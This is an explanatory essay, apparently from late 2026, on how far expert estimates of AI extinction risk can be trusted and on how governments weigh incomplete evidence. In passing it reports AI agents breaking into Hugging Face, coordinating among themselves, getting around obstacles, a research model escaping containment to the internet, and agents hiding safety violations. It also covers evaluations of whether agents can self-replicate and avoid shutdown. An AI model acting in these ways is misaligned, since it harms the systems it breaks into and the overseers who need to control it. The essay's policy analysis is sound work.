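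A study of catastrophic harm, short of extinction, produced higher estimates. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. The experts assessed each risk under two scenarios, according to MIT Sloan. Even in the scenario where people adopt practical safeguards over the next five years, they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of 24 kinds of risk (University of Queensland, 2026). Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said such levels would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. The catastrophes include financial and societal harms such as authoritarian takeover, so a person can accept these estimates and still put the chance of extinction far below 1%.

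### Forecasters who argued for months

Survey respondents seldom have to defend their answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants had to defend theirs. They were 80 specialists in various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions about politics and economics. Over several months they wrote out their reasons, tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

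The institute then looked for the source of the disagreement. In 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 at about 90%. So the sceptics still thought catastrophe this century was very unlikely, even though they had heard the arguments and expected the technology.

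When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included very bad outcomes other than extinction, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed, as the sceptics expected the world to change slowly enough for people to adapt, at least for several generations.

The participants also looked for events that would change their minds by 2030. The most useful question they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap. METR's 2026 finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not robust ones, partly meets that condition. By the participants' own estimate, it should leave most of the disagreement in place.

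Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason to trust their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk somewhat less. But the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and how much extinction risk they expected, so these results aren't a reason to adopt the highest estimate available.

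Later forecasts have concerned steps on the way to danger. In August 2025, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. These are different events, so the gap between the estimates does not show that opinion changed in those nine months. Within a few years we will know whether each event happened, whereas estimates of extinction risk can't be checked that soon.

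### The warnings of September 2026

The figures that alarmed the public in September came from individuals on social media. On 8 September, Coxon, 27, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing to build superintelligence that improves itself. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that he told CNN the next day that he was scared of AI being used to make itself more intelligent, not of present models.

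Hubinger replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was right about what people at the companies believe. His own estimate was of the chance that AI kills all humans, so it excludes catastrophes that some people survive. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, so he did not endorse all of Coxon's complaint.

Anna Wang of Anthropic called the view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". Christiano gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes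 him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". Hinton's own earlier estimate, cited in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), covers a much longer period.

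| Who | Chance of human extinction from AI | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | by 2100 |
| Median AI specialist, 2022 | 3% | by 2100 |
| Hinton | 10–20% | three decades |
| Hubinger | more than 10% | ten years |
| Irving | about 50% | no period stated |
| Williams | 70% | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates are similar in size but cover different periods, so they imply different annual risks. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10–20% over thirty years is only 0.4–0.7% a year. On the same assumption, Williams's figure is about 33% a year, and it applies only if the world does nothing.

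On 12 September, Amodei warned about swarms of agents seizing the internet and called for the industry to slow down, but he did not give a probability of extinction. In an essay in June, before the July break-ins, he had written only that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" those in cybersecurity and biology.

The swarm warning has a deadline, between March and September 2027, but the wording "could be capable of" makes it hard to refute. If no swarm seizes the internet by then, agents might have lacked the ability, or companies might have added the safeguards he asked for. A controlled test of whether agents could take over a large simulated network would be better evidence than waiting.

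### What the critics answered

Marcus objected that nobody had explained how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. RAND's study gives him some support, though it did not rule out extinction.

Sauvik Das, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts an earlier step. In ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), he says that a shortage of computing power and high-quality data is the main limit on further improvement in models. He therefore sees no plausible way for a model to improve itself until it escapes human control. He thinks it more plausible that someone could use AI to make a biological weapon, and he considers that a real risk.

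Chips and power stations take time to build, so Das's argument is good against an intelligence explosion over a weekend, but weaker against fast progress over a few years. Two months after he spoke, METR's time horizons were still growing quickly, so the shortage had not yet stopped progress. In the same article, Peter Slattery, a researcher on the Delphi study, gave the takeover scenario some credence but said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about whether the feedback loop would work.

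Philip Ball thinks that arguing about the percentages concedes too much. He points out that Coxon and Hubinger said nothing new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the danger in a 2014 book. In Ball's view, journalists hardly questioned them because everyone assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. He thinks the industry has spent years encouraging that assumption with a myth of exceptionally clever men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand. By his account, the myth makes AI's danger seem a natural result of its makers' genius, so those who warn of the danger flatter themselves. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who laments how journalists covering the story decide who counts as an expert.

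Ball's explanation of why people might believe the warnings cannot settle whether they are true. A company can exaggerate the power of its product and still be building something dangerous. But the September posts contained very little argument and relied on readers trusting the writers' judgement, so it matters a great deal who the writers are and what might have influenced them.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

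Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, even when they come from distinguished people. They point out that there are no past cases of superintelligence to count, as an insurer counts how many similar houses burned down last year. There is also no model of how advanced AI would behave that is comparable to the tested physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Conitzer (2026) partly agrees, arguing in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes when AI systems build better AI systems.

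That leaves personal judgement, which people can reasonably trust if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. For rare events, such a record is very hard to get. Suppose a forecaster says 1% on each of 100 independent questions when the right answer is 0.01%. The chance that none of the events happens is 99%, but it would still be 37% if 1% were right. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 questions without an event for the record to count clearly against the forecaster. No one has a record like that on global catastrophes, and we can't tell from a good record on elections whether someone's "1%" should have been a hundred times smaller.

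Some of the people who give these estimates also doubt their value. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling," according to Axios. Even *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the If Anyone Builds It campaign, complains that people in Silicon Valley trade the figures like baseball cards. It adds that a high figure can mean either that people can't prevent a catastrophe or that they could but won't.

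That ambiguity can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose someone accepts Williams's 70% for a world without regulation or a slowdown, thinks the risk would be 10% in a world with them, and considers the two worlds equally likely. Their overall estimate is 40%. If the warning then persuades governments to act, their estimate falls to 10%, although the technology has not changed.

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose a policy costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the extinction risk, and count each of eight billion lives as worth $1 million. The policy is worth its cost if the risk is above

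$100 billion ÷ (0.1 × $8,000 trillion) = 0.0125%

or one in 8,000. A government that rejects the policy as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not it ever writes down a number. And every estimate in the table above is on the same side of that line, so for this decision it would not matter who was right.

I think this reply shows that officials can't avoid judging how likely the danger is, but it doesn't make the estimates any more reliable. The assumption that the policy removes a tenth of the risk is as much of a guess as any probability of doom, and the policy might even increase the risk, for instance by leaving the most powerful AI in fewer hands. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. But their argument against trusting a figure of 10% applies equally to great confidence that the figure is close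 to zero.

### Inside knowledge, money and self-selection

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the September warnings deserve attention because they come from "the people doing the work" rather than from outside critics. Insiders do see some evidence first. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, could have known about the cryptographic weaknesses before anyone outside had heard of them. An insider who says that the next model is much better at hacking has probably seen the evidence. But whether a hostile superintelligence could defeat every army and police force also depends on politics, war and logistics, which people learn little about from training language models.

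According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has been better at predicting what AI will be able to do than how it will affect the world. In early 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months, which Fortune reports turned out to be largely true at Anthropic. The extinction estimates are mostly about AI's effects, the kind of prediction he has been worse at.

Financial interest is harder to assess because it can push either way. Saying that AI will be enormously powerful may help a company that is about to sell shares, while saying that it could kill everyone invites regulation. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and denied that the fear was marketing. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about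 AI's risks. The finding dates from 2024 and covers companies of all kinds, not just AI companies, but it doesn't fit the theory that the industry as a whole spreads fear for profit.

Self-selection is probably the bigger problem. Hubinger works on alignment, and Alex Turner, who also supported Coxon, said that preventing such a catastrophe had been his job at Google DeepMind. People who think the danger is imaginary seldom apply for that work. Journalists then choose which experts to feature. Zeteo presented nine people from the industry who were warning of the danger, while in Snoswell and colleagues' October 2025 article, three of five academics said that AI poses no existential risk. Because of this selection, we can't tell from either group what a typical researcher thinks.

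In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and are too numerous to dismiss as a few eccentrics. But the statement asks the US government to support tools for slowing development, and people could sign it without giving a probability or thinking extinction likely. Those who disagreed didn't sign, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how opinion is divided.

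Low response rates can have the same effect on surveys. If a fifth of researchers are very worried, and worried people are twice as likely to respond, they will make up a third of the respondents. The bias could equally run the other way if people who find the subject silly are more likely to respond.

The individual estimates are also not independent. Carlsmith admitted this about his own circle, and the staff of a few companies in one city read the same posts and go to the same parties. If fifty of them say 10% after years of talking to one another, that is much weaker evidence than the same estimate from fifty people who each worked it out alone.

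## How much evidence public bodies ask for before acting

While experts disagree about how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is, governments still have a policy, even if it is only to leave the law unchanged. Three official groups have assessed the evidence for them. In February 2024, a committee of the British House of Lords thought an existential catastrophe was almost certainly not coming soon. In February 2026, an international team of scientists thought the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control but were improving at the abilities that would require. In July 2026, a United Nations panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions. These conclusions could all be right, because the first is a forecast, the second describes existing systems, and the third concerns what can be proved.

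### Three official assessments

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses for *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). It concluded that existential risks, meaning global threats to human life, would almost certainly not materialise within three years, and that it was highly likely they would not within a decade. The three years end in February 2027, and the forecast has held so far.

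The ten-year forecast had weaker support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the committee that language models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. It is also unclear what the committee meant by "highly likely". It can hardly have meant 80–90%, as British intelligence analysts do, because it also called the chance of disaster remote and the wider concern exaggerated. The analysts' definition would leave a 10–20% chance of disaster within the decade, which is at least as high as Hubinger's estimate.

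The committee treated catastrophic risk separately from existential risk and defined it by thresholds such as more than 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of damage. Members thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told them that scientists understood the warning signs of a pandemic well but had no agreed signs for an AI catastrophe. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". Its finding was about catastrophic harm, but it also makes the existential forecast less reassuring, because the absence of warning signs is weak evidence of safety when people don't know what the signs are.

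One of the committee's scenarios involved agents that could navigate the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks. Research at the time suggested that nobody had such agents. Less than two and a half years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in fell far short of the committee's definition of a catastrophe, but it showed that an ability the committee had listed as missing had arrived within its three-year period.

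In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues made no forecast of this kind. They judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, based on what those systems failed to do. For example, models could not reliably get past identity checks to rent cloud computers, which a system would need to do to copy itself. They added that there was "insufficient evidence" to determine whether and how today's abilities and tendencies would scale up to a loss of control. Quoting only the finding about current systems therefore makes the assessment sound more reassuring than it was.

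The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts from every region of the world, says there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. It adds that cases of agents doing so are accumulating. In a press release from the panel (2026), its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, made a broader claim of his own, that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. The report says more mildly that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

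The lack of a guarantee shows very little by itself, since science can't guarantee that a new aircraft will never crash either. But an aircraft maker can show that dangerous failures are rarer than an agreed rate. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances of this kind for AI systems, which is a more serious gap than the lack of a guarantee.

The two assessments from 2026 are not independent. Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the other, and at least two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the earlier report. The panel also cites that report for some of its main points about evidence. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement between two independent reviews would be.

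### What changed after the incidents of 2026

The Lords committee does not appear to have revised its assessment since the break-ins of July 2026. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, told the Lords in November 2024 that the overall assessment "looks sound", according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). She also asked for better early warning indicators, so she evidently still thought they were inadequate more than nine months after the report. In the same debate, Lord Knight agreed that an AI catastrophe was not imminent but said that the risk still needed a regulatory response.

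Bengio and colleagues do not appear to have updated theirs either, and it covers only evidence published before December 2025. The incidents weaken parts of it. In February they wrote that agents lose track of their progress on longer tasks and often cannot adapt to unexpected obstacles, but in July agents kept a joint operation going for days and found ways around several obstacles. The conclusion that current systems could not put themselves permanently beyond control still looks right, though by a smaller margin, because the agents did not resist once OpenAI began shutting them down.

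Only the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is known to have returned to the question. It had published its report on 1 July, just before the break-ins, and on 21 September it released a brief about Hugging Face. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the main lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel's more serious concern was that current training methods may give agents aims of their own, and may lead them to break safety instructions on purpose and hide it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

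The panel defines loss of control more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do, counting any case in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July incident arguably met that definition for several days. Bengio and colleagues also require that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, and in July it was neither. A reader with the stricter definition in mind could easily find the title of the panel's announcement more alarming than its contents justify.

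The announcement also described the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". Wright (2026) repeated the word in a Gizmodo article, *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*. Two days later Bengio went further in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, telling the council that it faced an unprecedented threat. He was giving his own opinion, not a finding of either group that he leads.

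### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence dilemma as a choice between two mistakes, acting too early and waiting too long. The UN panel worries more about waiting, because by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it.

The evidence arrives slowly for several reasons. Researchers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and tests before release don't reliably predict how the model will behave afterwards. Developers know a great deal that outsiders don't, such as what data they used and which problems came up in training. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Competition also discourages further testing, since a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't.

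Lawmaking is slow too. The European Union began work on its AI law in 2019, and a lawyer told the Lords committee that it would not take effect until around 2025. Even if a country needed only two years from first draft to a law taking effect, the length of task that agents can complete would grow about elevenfold in that time if it doubled every seven months, and about a hundredfold at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. A law that names particular abilities could be out of date before it takes effect, which is a reason to write laws that set up a process for testing new systems and leave the details to be revised.

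The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave one example of regulating too early and one of regulating too late. An Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle waving a red flag, which now looks absurd. Seatbelts date from 1885, but Britain did not make drivers wear them until 1983. Both mistakes did harm, but Parliament could correct them. If regulation came too late to prevent an existential catastrophe, nobody could correct the mistake, so the dilemma is less symmetrical for that risk than for most others.

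"My message to governments is simple: do not wait," UN secretary-general António Guterres said at the launch of the panel's report, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. This was his conclusion and not a finding of the scientists, since the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. His message also leaves open what governments should do. Waiting can bring reassuring evidence, as it did when biologists learned that most work with recombinant DNA was safer than they had feared. A government that has already banned something may be reluctant to recognize such evidence.

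The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggested harder tests that change over time, better methods for examining what happens inside models, and monitoring of systems after release. These would produce evidence earlier, so governments would have to guess less. But someone has to make companies cooperate, which again raises the question of how much evidence would justify compelling them.

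### Evidence-based AI policy

Almost everyone says they want AI policy to follow the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this can go wrong if it means that regulators must meet a high standard of proof before they do anything. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The evidence available depends on who has looked, and on what companies let them see.
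2. New risks and risks that are hard to measure leave the least evidence, however serious they are.
3. A high standard of proof therefore leads governments to neglect those risks in particular.
4. Rules could produce the missing evidence, for example by requiring companies to report incidents or admit independent assessors.
5. But those are regulations too, so the same high standard blocks them.

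"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" concludes that the first aim of regulation should be to gather evidence about AI's risks. It lists 15 measures for doing so, including registers of models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. It also notes that industries have used the demand for more evidence to delay regulation before, as in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s.

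The comparison with tobacco is limited because by the mid-1960s doctors had large studies of smokers and nonsmokers, and the cigarette companies were disputing existing evidence. No comparable studies show that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The tobacco history is a good reason to distrust a company that keeps asking for more studies, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence about AI.

The events of 2026 support their argument about access. Outsiders learned what OpenAI's agents had been writing to one another because OpenAI let researchers in, and Anthropic found its own break-ins by searching its records. If either company had kept quiet, the public would have much less evidence about misaligned agents. Someone who wanted proof before regulating would then have had less reason to act, even though the danger would have been the same.

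Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, are more favourable to evidence-based policy. They ask how evidence should inform policy, what evidence exists now, and how policy can speed up the production of more. Their suggestions include encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about safety, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. Casper and colleagues want many of the same things. Bommasani and Casper were both in the writing group of the Bengio and colleagues report that described the evidence dilemma.

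So the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Their main difference is that Casper and colleagues are more afraid that the demand for evidence will become an excuse for delay, while Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on knowing whether a policy will work. That second concern also has a good basis, since the UN panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that people rarely measure how well they work in practice.

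A stricter view is that governments should act only after someone has demonstrated harm. It has merit because people can imagine unlimited harms, every rule imposes some burden, and courts already compensate people for many kinds of damage. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told the Lords committee that moving quickly risks poor rules with a chilling effect. But she also said that lawmakers who wait for harm may spend years on a complicated law that tries to unpick established businesses.

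Waiting for demonstrated harm is often sensible for fraud or faulty products, because the first cases are small and people can learn from them. It can't work for existential catastrophe, because the first clear demonstration might be the catastrophe itself. Supporters of waiting could reply that smaller harms would come first. That may be true if the danger grows gradually, but it is a prediction about AI that they would have to support with evidence.

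The evidence needed should also depend on the proposed action. Requiring a company to report break-ins is a fairly small burden, so a small chance of serious danger can justify it. Blocking a model that could help hospitals or scientists would be a far greater loss, so a government should want better evidence first. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee followed roughly this approach. It thought fears of extinction were exaggerated, but it still called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models and said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be naïve.

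### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In the 2025 biology trial, Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI, but their results were also compatible with AI multiplying a novice's chances of success by more than two and a half. If a law required extra safeguards only once someone had shown that a model helps novices, this trial would not have triggered them. If the law instead required safeguards until the developer had shown that the model does not double a novice's chances, the safeguards would have stayed in place after the trial.

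| Arrangement | Who has to show what | What happens if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Victims show that the system caused their loss | The model stays in use |
| Threshold for safeguards | Evaluators show that the model has, or might have, a dangerous ability | It depends on whether the rule says "has" or "might have" |
| Safety case | The developer shows that the system is safe enough for a particular use | The developer may not go ahead with that use |
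| Approval before release | The developer satisfies a regulator | The model stays off the market |

A threshold can require proof of danger before acting or proof of safety before relaxing protections. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Under that rule, doubt leads to more protection. But the developers had set the thresholds, run most of the tests and interpreted the results. The UN panel notes that these thresholds have no standardised evaluation or outside verification, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. It concluded that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

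Some laws set their threshold by the computing power used in training, which is much easier to check than a model's abilities but is a cruder measure. Developers can now improve a model's results by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so a model could stay under the threshold and still be very capable.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and other industries have long worked in a similar way. Russell told the Lords committee that nuclear operators have to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that developers of language models could not do this. John McDermid, an expert on safety-critical systems at the University of York, said civil aviation designs its software so that engineers can find faults quickly. Engineers traced the bug behind a 2014 failure of British air traffic control within 45 minutes. McDermid did not think anyone could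 yet analyse a language model in this way.

Governments that want to require safety cases therefore face an awkward choice. If regulators demand the standard applied to nuclear plants, no developer of a very capable model can meet it, and the requirement becomes a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but they should argue for it openly. If regulators accept whatever evidence developers can provide, a safety case may give little reason to believe that a system is safe. Arguments that a model is unable to cause serious harm are the easiest to check, but they stop working as models improve. A reasonable compromise might be to demand strong evidence for a few narrow claims, such as that staff can shut a system down, and to admit that other claims remain uncertain.

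Approval before release is the most familiar arrangement, because medicines go through it. McLean told the committee that AI did not yet have tests that would approximate even the first stage of a drug trial. Approval before release can also come too late. A new drug does little while it is still in the laboratory, but most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. A regulator who examined only finished products would have had no say over that model. Any rule meant to prevent a loss of control has to apply while companies are still training models and using them internally.

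### The pauses of 2026 and the plan to pace development

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. That incident fell far short of showing that a catastrophe was close, but OpenAI apparently thought a failure of containment justified the second pause.

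In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It has introduced safety cases, and it requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Requiring approval only before release would leave use by staff unreviewed. A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

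The fast stop is useful, but most of the delay in July came before anyone gave an order. OpenAI took more than a week to find out what its agents were doing. The company also decides for itself when to pause, what counts as a good enough safety case and when to start again. Putting the burden of proof on the developer means less when the developer also decides whether it has met that burden.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants some of these decisions to be set by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

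The wait is an unusual answer to the evidence dilemma because nobody has to prove anything to start it. It would give evaluators time to look before a possibly misaligned model could influence its successor, but 90 days may not be long enough. One of Anthropic's own break-ins happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, so a 90-day wait that began with the incident would have ended months before the discovery. Evaluators inside the company might have found it sooner. The wait's usefulness would therefore depend heavily on the rest of the plan, and on what happens if the evaluators are still unsure when it ends. If the company may then go ahead, those who fear harm would again have to prove their case.

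A company that waited alone could also lose its lead to one that didn't, since agents' time horizons would grow by roughly 45–75% in 60 to 90 days at METR's latest doubling time. A country could have the same worry about its rivals. This is a reason to require the wait by law, but a national law would not bind developers abroad.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for instance by making compliance too expensive for all but large companies. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could pay for evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small competitor could. Requiring approval before release could also be especially hard on developers of open-weight models, who can't withdraw a model if the regulator later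 changes its mind.

But the charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A wait before using a much stronger model restricts the leading companies, including Anthropic, and hardly affects a start-up that has no such model. The Lords committee warned about capture in 2024 but still wanted mandatory tests. It called for more transparency about conflicts of interest, and Stowell later added that any tests should apply only to the largest and riskiest models. Lawmakers could ask who would choose and pay the evaluators, and whether the evaluators could publish a finding that a company disliked. They would learn more about capture from the answers than from a chief executive's support for the plan.

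According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026.

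## Rules for deciding when the evidence is incomplete

A member of Congress who has to vote on one of these bills can't wait for experts to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for decisions like this one, but the rules often lead to opposite conclusions about AI. Sometimes two people reach opposite conclusions from the same rule because one has thought of a scenario that the other left out.

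### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up over all the outcomes. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total. Suppose that delaying the next generation of AI models costs society 1 unit, because new medicines arrive later and the economy grows more slowly, and that an existential catastrophe would cost 10,000 units. If the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by r, it pays when

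r × 10,000 > 1

so r has to be more than 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points. A delay that lowered the risk from 5% to 4.9% would save 10 units on average, ten times what it cost.

But a delay can also make other disasters more likely. If it raises the probability of some equally bad outcome by s, it pays only when

(r − s) × 10,000 > 1

If r and s are both 0.1 percentage points, they cancel out and the delay loses 1 unit. If s is instead half of r, the delay has a net gain of 4 units.

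*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives reasons why s might be large. Powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, a richer society might spend more on preventing disasters, and authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research if democracies restricted it. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* responds to the point about lost benefits. A slowdown might mean finding a cure for cancer a bit later, a much smaller loss than everyone dying. That is a good reason to treat the harm from a delay as small in the calculation, but it doesn't rule out a less careful rival taking the lead.

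The main trouble with the rule is that it requires an estimate of how much a policy would change the risk, while the surveys and forecasts estimate the total risk. Someone could be sure that the risk is 5% and have no idea whether a six-month delay would raise or lower it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object that even the direction of a policy's effects is uncertain. This is a more serious problem than an unreliable total, which usually changes the size of the answer but not its sign. The formula is still useful for identifying what to find out. A delay in which evaluators examine the new model should have a larger r than one in which everybody just waits.

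### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic tomorrow to repay you a quadrillion times what is in it. Even if you think there is only one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, the expected repayment is a thousand times the contents of your wallet, so under the rule of maximizing expected value you should hand it over. If you believe him even less, he can promise more. Most people conclude that something goes wrong when we multiply tiny probabilities by enormous values.

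Critics suspect that the case for preventing extinction relies on the same trick, especially when it counts all the people who might ever live. Some scholars go further and treat extinction as an infinite loss, as Pascal treated the loss of heaven. Winter and Bullock reply that the possible benefits of AI might also be infinite, in which case the calculation gives no answer.

Bengio replies that 5%, the median estimate in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, is far too high for the comparison with Pascal to hold, and that losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable. The 5% is uncertain, as he partly concedes, but his reply also works with much lower estimates. In the example above, someone who puts the risk at 5% should accept the delay if it removes one five-hundredth of the risk. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the delay would have to remove about one thirty-eighth, and at the 0.12% where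 the sceptics ended their debate, one twelfth.

The objection is stronger against claims about small contributions. A person who gives $100 to a safety charity might lower the risk by one part in a trillion, so the case for giving would again depend on enormous stakes. A government that can regulate the few companies training the largest models has much more influence.

Winter and Bullock come close to the mugger's reasoning when they argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparing to regulate AI. They write that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would still be worth its cost a thousand times over, because of the 5% chance of "some positive impact". Whether it would be depends on the size of the impact. If the measure costs 1 unit and has a 5% chance of working, it has to cut the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points when it works to be worthwhile.

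### The precautionary principle

Doctors suspected that asbestos caused lung disease long before anyone proved it, and regulators who waited for proof acted too late for many people. Experiences like this led to the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts a weak version with a strong one. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement of 1998, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, went further. It called for precautions even when science has not fully established the causes, and it put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

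The philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the precautionary principle has a damage condition (how bad the harm would be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence for it has to be) and a remedy. For AI, nearly everyone accepts that extinction meets the damage condition, so the disagreement is about the other two. If the principle bans anything whose harm someone can imagine, it forbids almost any new technology. If it requires proof of harm before acting, it is no longer precautionary.

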